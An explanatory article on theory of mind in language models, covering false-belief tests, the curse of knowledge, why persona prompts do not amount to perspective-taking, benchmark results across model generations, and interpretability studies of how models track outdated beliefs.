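# Theory of mind in language model agents, and why a persona prompt is not perspective-taking

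## What theory of mind, perspective-taking and persona prompts are

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe, want and intend, and to use those mental states to explain or predict what they do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper about chimpanzees. Philosophers also speak of mindreading or folk psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an everyday example. Steve wants a banana and believes there are none left at home but some at the grocery store. Anyone who knows this can explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and meet him there.

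Research focuses mostly on beliefs, which are only one kind of mental state. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of tests and methods, lists seven: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone sees or hears) and non-literal communication such as sarcasm.

Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have theory of mind. They took most of their tests from child psychology. Many users who want an answer from someone's point of view tell the model to be that person, without considering whether it has theory of mind.

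### The false-belief task

In the standard test of theory of mind, a child hears a short story. Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for the ball? The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. A child who says "the box" has reported where the ball is and ignored what Sally thinks. The story works as a test because Sally's belief is false. If she knew everything the child knows, the child could answer correctly without considering what she thinks.

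Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first version of the false-belief test in 1983, with a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. In later experiments, the change came at around the fourth birthday. Psychologists still dispute what that age means. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed a wordless version to 15-month-old infants, who looked longer when an actor reached for a toy in a place where she had no reason to expect it. Some researchers think the infants were attributing beliefs to the actor, while others think they only pictured the world as she last saw it, without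 judging what she believed.

A single right answer about Sally proves little, so experimenters add controls. They ask where the ball really is (the reality question) and where it was at the beginning (the memory question), and a child who fails either one probably did not follow the story. They also use a true-belief version, in which Sally watches Anne move the ball, so she will look in the box. Without this version, a child or program that always named the ball's first location would pass every time.

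Questions about belief are also classified by order, which is the number of mental states one has to attribute to answer them. "Where will Sally look?" is first-order, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order. In the classic second-order story, again from Perner and Wimmer, John and Mary are in the park, and an ice cream man tells them he will stay there all afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then changes his mind and tells John that he is driving his van to the church. On the way he meets Mary and tells her too, but John does not know that she knows. The correct answer to "Where does John think Mary will go for ice cream?" is therefore the park.

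The same situation can occur in office work. Ana manages a project for a client. On a Monday call, she and two colleagues, Ben and Carla, agree to deliver on Friday. Ana leaves the call early. Ben then remembers that the test lab closes on Thursday, and he and Carla move the deadline to Wednesday. Before either of them tells Ana, the client calls her and asks when the work will arrive. Ana will say Friday because, like Sally, she missed the change, whereas someone with the full transcript of the call knows about it, as the child does.

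| What happens | Question | Right answer | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana leaves before the change | When is the work due? | Wednesday | Reality |
| Ana leaves before the change | Which date did the team agree on first? | Friday | Memory |
| Ana leaves before the change | What will Ana tell the client? | Friday | First-order, false belief |
| Ana stays to the end | What will Ana tell the client? | Wednesday | First-order, true belief |
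| Ana leaves; Carla texts her the new date without telling Ben | What does Ben think Ana will tell the client? | Friday | Second-order, false belief |

### Setting aside and filling in

Perspective-taking means reasoning about a situation from what another person can perceive, knows and wants, while setting aside what one knows oneself. These two tasks have different requirements.

A reader of the transcript first has to set Wednesday aside, which the transcript makes possible by showing who was on the call and when Ana left it. The reader also has to fill in whatever Ana knows or wants that the transcript leaves out. Perhaps Ana always gives clients an extra day's margin and will say Monday, or perhaps the client wrote to her the night before. Filling this in takes information about Ana or, failing that, a guess from what project managers usually do. A reader who fails to set Wednesday aside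 gives an answer that Ana could not give, while one who fills in badly gives an answer that she could give but wouldn't.

Developmental psychologists have some evidence that setting aside one's own knowledge is difficult in itself. In *Children Are Cursed*, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom tested three- to five-year-olds on what another person knew. The children made errors only when they knew more than the other person, and the younger ones made more of them. A 2021 study, *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, used a false-belief task that children could pass without overcoming their own knowledge. Younger children did as well on it as older ones. So three-year-olds may find the Sally-Anne task hard in good part because they struggle to set aside their knowledge of where the ball is, not because they lack the concept of false belief.

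### The curse of knowledge in adults

That pull is called the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when reasoning about someone who knows less. Adults pass the Sally-Anne task easily, so detecting the curse in them requires a finer measure. Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, asked for probabilities instead of a single answer. Their participants read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to a different container and then rearranges all four containers, so that the red one ends up where the blue one had been. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container, in percentages adding up to 100.

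Some participants read that the violin was now in the red container, while others read only that it was in "another container". Vicki's belief is the same in both cases, so any difference between the groups must come from what the participants knew. Those who knew about the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there at 34%, compared with 23% among those who did not. For the blue container, the figures were 59% and 71%. When the violin was moved to a purple container in a different place, knowing this made no significant difference. Birch and Bloom concluded that private knowledge biases adults when it points to a place where Vicki might plausibly look anyway.

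The effect is probably smaller than this. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the violin task seven more times with larger samples. They pooled the results and estimated the effect of knowledge at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original data. They also doubted that the task measures egocentrism cleanly, because in some of their experiments knowing that the violin was in the purple container also shifted the ratings for the red one, and not always in the same direction.

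Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, suspected that the participants in those replications had seen Vicki as an outsider, which might weaken the bias. In three experiments with about 1,300 people, they varied whether the false belief was held by someone of the participants' own ethnic group, someone of another, or a dog. The curse of knowledge appeared again overall, and social distance made no reliable difference to it, even for the dog. The gap between the large and small estimates therefore remains unexplained, but the existence of the bias looks fairly secure. The bias shifts judgments without reversing them, since even the informed participants in the original study thought the blue container was by far the most likely.

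One common explanation is that people start from their own view and adjust away from it, but often stop too early. Farrar and Ostojić take this explanation from the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues.

### Two accounts of how people do it

Philosophers and psychologists have debated since the 1980s how people make predictions such as that Ana will say Friday. According to theory-theory, people reason from general rules about minds, most of which they could not state. One such rule is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Another might be that people do not learn of announcements made after they have left. People apply these rules to the facts about Ana and infer that she will say Friday.

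According to simulation theory, people don't need such a body of rules because they can use their own minds to simulate other people's. They imagine having left the call with Ana's belief about Friday, imagine the client's question, let their ordinary decision-making run on these pretend inputs, and attribute the result to Ana. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate it from aerodynamic theory or test a model in a wind tunnel, and in simulation theory the predictor's own mind is the model.

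Simulation only works if the simulator keeps their own beliefs out of it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "quarantining" one's own mental states. This is hard because people assume by default that others think as they do. Defenders of simulation therefore cite the curse of knowledge as evidence for their view, since it is the error one would expect from incomplete quarantining. Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, argued instead that people's errors do not fit simulation, and that children and adults predict thoughts and decisions from an intuitive theory of the mind, much as they predict falling objects from an intuitive physics.

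The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised an older objection. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on my knowledge of physics. Pretending to be another person might likewise depend entirely on a theory of how people think. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that people, unlike bridges, are similar enough for one mind to stand in for another. Most researchers now expect some mixture of theory and simulation, but they disagree on the proportions.

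### What a persona prompt adds to a model's input

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Apart from what it learned in training, it can use only what is in its context window, the text it can process at once. For a question about Ana, that would be the instructions, the transcript and the question. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts to the feedback. To build an agent from a language model, programmers wrap the model in code called the harness, which writes its prompts, calls tools such as email or a web browser, and keeps track of what has happened so far. The harness therefore controls which text reaches the model, and this matters a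 good deal when several people in a story know different things.

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person or type of person, such as "You are Ana, a cautious project manager." It looks very much like simulation theory put into practice. Robert Gordon, one of the founders of that theory, compared understanding another person to acting. In his account, the simulator becomes the other person in imagination, so that "I" refers to that person, rather than asking what they would do in the other's place. "You are Ana" seems to be an instruction to do exactly this.

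Suppose a model receives the full transcript and is asked what Ana will tell the client. A poor answer would be "The work will arrive on Wednesday." With the persona prompt in front, the answer might become "We're aiming for Wednesday, but let me confirm with the team before you plan around it." This sounds much more like a cautious project manager, but it still contains a date that Ana has never heard. The prompt added a sentence to the context window and removed nothing, so the new deadline and Ben's remark about the test lab are still there.

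A model may still answer correctly. The transcript shows when Ana left, and a capable model can work out from this that she will say Friday, with or without the persona prompt. But then the model itself has set aside what Ana doesn't know. The persona prompt helps, if at all, by adding a little information about Ana that the transcript may not contain, such as that she is cautious. Gordon's actor has to hold back what they know as well as take on the role, and "You are Ana" mentions only the role. Whether a model will hold back what Ana doesn't know without being told to is an empirical question, and experimenters have found a curse of knowledge in models too. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies the holding-back half of simulation theory more literally with SimToM, a prompting method in which the model first picks out the events a character knows about and then answers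 from those alone.

Heal and Goldman's reply to Dennett is also harder to apply to language models. It depends on human minds being similar, and we can't assume that a language model resembles a project manager the way two project managers resemble each other, so a model's "Ana" could be mostly a theory of what project managers say.

### Explicit, applied and functional theory of mind

Theory of mind can be explicit, applied or functional, and how much each kind matters depends on what one wants from the model. Explicit theory of mind is correctly stating what someone believes or knows when asked, for instance that Ana, who missed a change to a deadline, still thinks it is Friday. Applied theory of mind is using that mental state to predict or judge behaviour, for instance predicting that Ana will tell the client Friday, or judging that she is not lying when she does. Functional theory of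 mind is adapting one's own actions to what another agent knows, believes or intends, as when an office assistant built on a language model notices that Ana missed the change and sends her the new date before the client calls.

Chen and colleagues trace the terms "explicit" and "applied" to SimpleToM, a 2024 set of two-sentence stories. The term "functional" comes from Matthew Riemer and colleagues, who contrast it with "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict someone's mental states or behaviour. In their example, someone plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock. A player with only literal theory of mind can predict rock and still lose by playing scissors. Ana's assistant could similarly answer every question about her beliefs correctly but never send the message.

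## Answering questions about what a character believes

Most tests of theory of mind in language models consist of a story, a question about what someone in it believes, and an answer key. In the office example, the question would be when Ana thinks the work is due. Scores have risen so far since 2023 that the classic stories no longer separate good models from very good ones. Models still make errors when they have to track several people who have heard different things. The number of errors depends heavily on the answer format and on whether the model reasons before answering.

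### How researchers build and score the tests

Researchers write the stories by hand, fill templates with random names and objects, or have a language model write stories that people then check. The model under test gets the whole text, including the events the character missed. It then picks an option, names a place, lists people or writes a sentence or two. A simple program can check an option letter or a place name against the answer key, but longer answers need a human grader or a second language model as judge, and judges make mistakes.

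The question format and scoring method affect what a score means. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, and the options can give clues to the answer. Averaging over single questions also gives a higher score than counting a story only if every answer about it is right. For example, a model that has a 90% chance of getting each of five questions right, with independent errors, has only a 59% chance of getting all five right.

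A model may also recognise the Sally-Anne story from memory, since it appears in many textbooks and web pages. Getachew and Saparov (2025) tested this in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* with StorySim, a program that generates random stories about people moving between places. GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 both scored 100% on the Sally-Anne story. On random stories of the same length (five events), GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%.

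### Early successes and the alterations that broke them

The argument began in early 2023, when Michal Kosinski released a paper suggesting that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. To rule out memorised answers, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, each with true-belief controls and reversed versions (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the results published in 2024, the oldest of the 11 models solved no tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo solved about 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, roughly the level of six-year-old children. Kosinski thought the ability could be a by-product of learning language, but accepted that the models might be using a strategy unlike the human one.

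Tomer Ullman replied within weeks. He took standard false-belief stories that a GPT-3 model could handle and changed one detail. In some versions the container became transparent, so the character could see what was inside. In others he asked about a different character's belief. Accuracy dropped sharply. In the office example, an equivalent change would be to have Ana leave the call but keep the live transcript open on her screen. Someone who follows what Ana can see will answer Wednesday, but a program that has only learned the pattern "person leaves, thing changes, person is wrong" will still answer Friday.

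One reply is that the models could represent beliefs well enough but lacked knowledge of the world because they had learned only from text. Pi and colleagues (2024) rewrote Ullman's prompts to state the missing inference, for instance that a person can see what is in a transparent bag, and some of the failures disappeared. This explains the errors, but they still count to some extent against the models, since working out what someone can see is a large part of perspective-taking.

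Another reply is that adults also fail some altered items, so a model's error means little until people have tried the same item. It is fair to ask for that comparison, and adults fail some belief questions surprisingly often, as the higher-order tests below show. But this seems a weak defence of errors on the transparent-bag items. Stories that look hard are also not always hard for people, as twelve students averaged 96% on StorySim questions.

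Melanie Sclar and colleagues built ExploreToM, a program that searches for story structures on which models fail. In 2024, accuracy on its stories fell as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. These are worst-case figures, because the program selects stories for their difficulty. They show that such stories were easy to find, but give little indication of how often those models would have failed on an ordinary story.

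### Reasoning models and rewording

Newer models that reason before answering do much better on altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Because Ullman's items had been online for years, they wrote 14 new ones on the same principles. Claude was the only model they could run both with and without reasoning, so it is the most informative case. It got full marks on ten of the 14 items with reasoning, but earned only seven of the ten points available on those same items without it.

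In one item, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. He then reads the label. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the experimenters asked why, it reversed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the toys and knew the label was wrong. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and that it probably does not add a new kind of theory of mind. The Jake example fits that conclusion, but 14 items are too few to confirm it.

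Only GPT-5 scored any marks on the other four items, getting half marks on two of them. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Presumably this is wrong because the flower is in plain sight on the suitcase when Adu comes in. De Haan and colleagues think this is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Claude's summary also suggests the simpler explanation that the model recognised a familiar type of story and stopped checking the details.

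Long stories also remain difficult for models. Getachew and Saparov gave several models random stories of 100 events and asked second-order questions, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. As a control, they asked for the same location without mentioning beliefs, by asking where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her. Every model did better on the control, so trouble keeping track of events did not fully explain their errors on the belief question. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, released years apart, differed by only nine points on the belief question.

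### Who heard what in a conversation

FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in late 2023, is closer to the situation on Ana's call. It consists of 256 small-talk conversations in which people come and go. Someone leaves, the others discuss something new, and the person may return later without having heard it. The model reads the entire conversation as an outside observer. It then answers several kinds of question about the same piece of missed information, which for Ana's call would look like this:

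| Question type | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | When is the work due? | Wednesday |
| Belief | When does Ana think the work is due? | Friday |
| Answerability | Who knows the correct answer to the fact question? | Ben and Carla |
| Information access | The work is due on Wednesday. Who knows this? | Ben and Carla |

The last three all depend on knowing that Ana had left, so anyone who has understood this should get them all right, whatever the format. Kim and colleagues therefore added a strict score called "All", which counts a set of questions only if the model answers every theory-of-mind question in it correctly. They called success on some formats and failure on others "illusory theory of mind". In 2023 the highest "All" score was GPT-4's 12.3, while graduate students scored 87.5 and did about equally well on every format.

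In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. That is a very large improvement in under three years, but still about 20 points below the students. The models did best on belief questions with two options, and remained clearly below people when they had to list everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question about it. Making a list requires judging each person in the conversation, with no wording to suggest which of them matters.

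The wrong answers fell into two main types. In the first, a model credited a latecomer with knowing what was said before they arrived. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a village in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as knowing the story because Josue had told it to the group, which looks like the curse of knowledge.

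At other times a model was too cautious, which made its lists too short. In a conversation about support networks, Tatianna arrives and talks about using her own difficulties to help others, and Jada replies approvingly while Cash listens. GPT-5.5 answered as if nobody's beliefs had changed until someone explicitly said they had. An office assistant that underestimates what Ana knows would send her messages she doesn't need, whereas one that overestimates what she knows would never warn her about the new deadline.

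The rerun differed from the original in ways that limit the comparison. It used 174 of the 870 question sets, sampled to preserve the mix of conversation lengths and question types. With a sample of that size, GPT-5.5's score could be off by about seven points either way from chance alone. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the students is larger than that, but the differences among the four models may well not be. The rerun also used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, as the judge, while the 2023 version relied on string matching and a measure of textual similarity, methods that can mark a correct free-text answer as wrong. Fairer marking could therefore explain part of the rise from 12.3, though surely not most of it.

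Some of the answers in the answer key are also doubtful. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves, and later Nina enters and says that she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina does not know the tradition, because she wasn't there when he explained it. A model answered that Collin believes she does know it, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That answer is at least as good as the key's. Because a single answer marked wrong fails the whole set, a few items like this could lower everyone's "All" score, perhaps including the students'.

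### Right answers without a full record of who knows what

A model can correctly answer one question about what a character believes and still get other beliefs in the story wrong. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by asking models to list everything each character believes. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, yet list that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob can't believe that, because he doesn't know she moved it.

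The test contains 895 stories and a reference list of 22,343 facts and beliefs. Bawatneh and colleagues scored each model's list with F1, which combines the share of the list's entries that are correct with the share of reference entries the model found. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6%, although it answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Rankings also differed between the two tasks, with Gemma-3 27B second at listing beliefs and ninth at answering questions.

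In a separate task, models were given the beliefs and had to label them. They were good at telling first-order from second-order beliefs, but much worse at saying whether a piece of information was private, shared between some of the characters or public, with accuracies between 56% and 75%. Bawatneh and colleagues also found models that answered every question about a story correctly while assuming that an absent character knew what had happened. This is the same mistake as with Nathaniel, and questions about the outcome alone would not have revealed it.

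The absolute F1 scores are not very reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and it had scored only 72.9% against lists made by people. GPT-5 judged whether two statements meant the same thing, and replacing it with Llama-3.3 70B raised the scores by 14 to 19 points. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, as did the finding that they extract facts more reliably than they assign them to people. None of the ten models is newer than 2025.

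In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025 on 46 types of task from developmental psychology, using more than 8,000 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English. The Llama-2 models of 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max passed 80%. Models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal language, mostly scoring between 80% and 95%. Scores on beliefs and knowledge varied widely between models, and models scored about 15 points lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones.

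The models were by far worst at working out what someone else perceives, such as how a set of objects looks from another person's position. The median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so something must have drawn the models to particular wrong answers. The human annotators agreed with each other on all of these items. GPT-5.1 also scored only 62% on the See-Know task, which tests the link between seeing something and knowing it, compared with 96% on a task about hidden emotions that children master later.

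Tong and colleagues read this reversal of the childhood order as a sign that models imitate theory of mind through patterns in text. The results are compatible with that, but a model could also fail the perception items because it is bad at geometry, since they describe spatial layouts in words. They also required every model to reply with just a letter, which rules out written reasoning. GPT-5.1 drafted most of the items, and the team reviewed those where annotators disagreed with its answers. This may have made the test somewhat easier for GPT-5.1 than for the other models.

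### Comparisons with people

Other tests concern why someone said something. The Strange Stories, developed by the psychologist Francesca Happé in 1994, are short scenes involving lies, white lies, sarcasm, misunderstandings and double bluffs. The respondent has to explain in their own words why a character said what they did. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave a large set of theory-of-mind tests, including these, to people and to three models. Babarczy and colleagues report that GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on many of them. Its weak point was faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Llama-2 70B, a weaker model overall, scored higher than people on faux pas, but follow-up tests suggested that this was because it tended to assume that characters were ignorant. True-belief controls are meant to catch this kind of bias.

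Later models answer nearly all of the Strange Stories correctly. Babarczy and colleagues wrote versions with fewer clues and more distracting detail. These changes lowered the scores of earlier and smaller models, but GPT-4o performed about as well as people even in the hardest condition. In the data that *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) draws on, 119 of 120 GPT-4 answers and all 120 GPT-5 answers were correct. The 50 people in the GPT-4 comparison got 295 of 400 right, or 74%. De Haan and colleagues also found scores near the maximum, with a few points lost on sarcasm and double bluff. Some of the answers marked wrong were defensible. For example, a father who walks into a flour-covered kitchen and remarks on how clean it is may be sarcastic, or he may not have seen the flour yet.

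A language model can match people on a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks never check for what psychologists mean by theory of mind, a causal model linking mental states to behaviour. They built a test for such a model and concluded that GPT-4o falls short. The same system can therefore match people on the Strange Stories and fail a test designed around a stricter definition.

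Researchers can also infer a player's beliefs from the player's choices instead of asking about them. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with models from 2025 in two repeated games against computer opponents. In one of them, the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. To do well, the player must anticipate how the employer will react to the player's past choices. GPT-5's average payoff did not differ significantly from people's. GPT-4.1 did much worse and chose to work in only about 5% of rounds, but it did about as well as people once the prompt made it predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

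The other game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 beat the human average at every level. People did slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better. These games test functional theory of mind in a narrow setting, with a single opponent. Both sides see every move, so the games don't test whether a model can set aside something the opponent never learned.

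### When a higher-order question is really higher-order

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Siy, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compared adults with five language models on statements about handwritten stories. GPT-4 performed at adult level overall and exceeded adults on sixth-order statements. Taken at face value, this result means that a model from 2023 could follow longer chains of "she thinks that he believes" than most people can.

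*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number of mental states in a question is a poor measure of its difficulty. Suppose someone asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake, and all knew that the others were watching, the answer is its new location. The question is grammatically fourth-order, but answering it doesn't require keeping four perspectives apart.

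They propose to count events instead. Take the question of what deadline Ben thinks Ana has in mind. It contains a chain of two people, and the method looks at each starting portion of the chain in turn: what Ben believes, then what Ben believes that Ana believes. For each portion, one finds the latest event that settles it. If Ana left the call early, the change to Wednesday settles Ben's own belief, but his belief about Ana's belief still rests on the earlier agreement on Friday. These are two separate events, so the question has an effective order of two. If Ana stayed, the change settles both, and the effective order is one. For a chain of *k* people whose portions are settled by events *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the effective order is the number of distinct events among them:

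*r* = |{*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*

By this measure, most existing tests are easier than their labels suggest. In Hi-ToM, a widely used benchmark, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and for 85% the answer is either the same as for a shorter chain or the object's real location. Only 6.6% of ExploreToM's second-order location questions really have two levels, so the benchmark's difficulty must come mainly from something else. In the test used by Siy and colleagues, the sixth-order statements contain three or four nested mental states, partly because the numbering includes the reader's own, and their average effective order is two. GPT-4 may well have beaten adults on these statements, but that is not evidence of sixth-order reasoning.

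You et al. then built HopToM, a test in which every main question has full effective order and the model must answer without being given options. They tested four recent models on it in September 2026, first without extended reasoning. Twenty people also answered questions about three of the stories.

| Order | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average of four models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.0% | 69.5% | 73.5% | 58.3% |
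| Second | 62.0% | 33.0% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Third | 58.5% | 42.5% | 43.6% | 58.3% |
| Fourth | 32.5% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Fifth | 36.0% | 21.5% | 21.9% | 11.7% |

The fall is steep, but these figures are not the limit of what the models can do. With extended reasoning switched on, the four-model average was 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. The human scores call for even more caution. Participants could not reread the stories, so the test also measured memory, and their 58% on first-order questions is far below what adults manage on ordinary false-belief tasks. The human results do support the older point about altered items, because adults evidently rely on shortcuts too. At fourth order, they scored 41.7% on control questions with a shortcut, compared with 6.7% on those without one.

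Answer format made an even larger difference for one model. When You and colleagues offered seven answer options, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the same questions rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, while GPT-6 Sol's barely changed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell. A model can use the options to eliminate wrong answers, so the higher score probably overstates how well Opus 5.5 follows the chain. Still, a gap of nearly 60 points on the same stories is a good reason to distrust any single score for a model's theory of mind.

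The wrong answers also followed a pattern. You et al. examined two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, in more detail. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's matched the correct answer to a shorter version of the question. When asked what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks, the models often gave what Amy thinks Ben thinks, or just what Amy thinks.

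## How a language model works out a false belief internally

A model that answers correctly about Sally may have matched the story to similar ones from its training, used machinery that deals specifically with beliefs, or used a general method for keeping track of anything that changes. If the model's weights are public, researchers can investigate which it did by recording the numbers it computes on the way to an answer and changing some of them to see what happens. So far the evidence mostly favours the general method, but it comes from short stories and mainly from mid-sized models.

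### Attention heads and activation patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a query, compares it with a key at every earlier token, and copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A higher logit means the model is more likely to produce that token.

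Researchers use activation patching to find out what an attention head contributes. They run the model on two prompts, save the head's output from the first run, and substitute it for the same head's output in the second. If the answer shifts, the head carries something that differs between the prompts. Suppose Ana leaves the call early in the first transcript and stays to the end in the second. If patching a head from the first run into the second moves the answer from Wednesday towards Friday, the head may carry the information that Ana missed the change, or it may just carry the word "Friday". Researchers need more carefully matched prompts to tell which.

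### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, designed such prompts for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model from 2024 with 48 layers of 40 heads each. They repeated some of the tests on Gemma-2-27B-it. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. They compared stories like this with two tasks that involve no beliefs at all:

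| Task | Outdated | Up to date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice leaves before Bob moves the truck | Alice watches Bob move the truck | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before the move | Someone photographs the truck after the move | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Python | *b* is a copy of the list *a*, and the program then changes *a* | *b* is a second name for the list *a*, and the program then changes *a* | What is the changed item in *b*? |

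In each task something represents the world (or the list), and the question is whether it has kept up with a change.

The prompts come in pairs. In some pairs, both prompts have the same answer, but Alice's belief is out of date in only one. For example, in one prompt Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and in the other she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so the answer to both is Elm Avenue. Patching a head from the first run into the second should change nothing if the head carries only the words "Elm Avenue". If the head carries "this belief is out of date", patching it should push the model towards the truck's original place in the second story, Juniper Lane. Juniper Lane is the right answer to neither prompt, so the model can't have copied it from the first run. In other pairs only the answer differs, and in the rest both the answer and whether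 the belief is out of date differ.

Sahin and colleagues gave each head a causal mediation score. It measures how far the patch shifts the model's preference from the correct answer towards the answer their hypothesis predicts. With *L* for the logits in the normal run and *L*′ for those in the patched run, the score is

*s* = (*L*′[predicted] − *L*′[correct]) − (*L*[predicted] − *L*[correct])

If Juniper Lane's logit is four below Elm Avenue's before the patch and one below it after, the head scores 3. Scoring all 1,920 heads shows which ones matter for a given kind of change.

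The heads that responded to whether the belief was outdated were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that responded to the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two profiles were only weakly correlated (r = 0.21). For pairs in which both the answer and whether the belief was outdated changed, adding the two profiles head by head predicted the new profile closely (r = 0.98), and better than either did alone (0.81 and 0.72). Gemma showed the same pattern. The addition is approximate, since the best fit for Qwen gave the answer profile a weight of 0.79 instead of 1. Even so, the model seems to solve the task in two steps, first detecting in its middle layers whether the belief still matches the world, then retrieving the corresponding location in later layers.

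The outdatedness profile for beliefs was similar to the one for photographs (r = 0.76) and even more similar to the one for Python (r = 0.90). Python's closer match is surprising because the photograph prompts use the same truck and streets as the belief stories. Shared wording therefore can't be the main reason for the overlap. Memorised Sally-Anne stories can't be the main reason either, unless the model has learned a template abstract enough to cover Python lists.

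### Steering beliefs with photographs

Similar profiles show that the same heads matter in each task, but the heads could still carry different signals. Sahin and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. For 22 of the mid-layer heads, they averaged the difference between the heads' outputs on outdated and up-to-date prompts. They could calculate this average difference, called a direction, from any of the three tasks and add it to the heads' outputs while the model answered questions from another.

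On belief questions, directions from photographs shifted the model's preference towards the other location by 23.2 logits more than random directions did. Directions from the belief stories shifted it by 20.9, and those from Python by 15.6. These shifts are very large, since each logit multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2.7. The belief directions had an advantage, because the experimenters calculated and tested them on the same prompts, but the photograph directions still had a larger effect.

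Steering worked less well the other way round. On photograph questions, belief directions had 68% of the effect of photograph directions, and Python directions had 23%. On Python questions, belief and photograph directions each had less than 40% of the effect of Python directions. The tasks clearly share a signal, but each also seems to involve something specific to that task.

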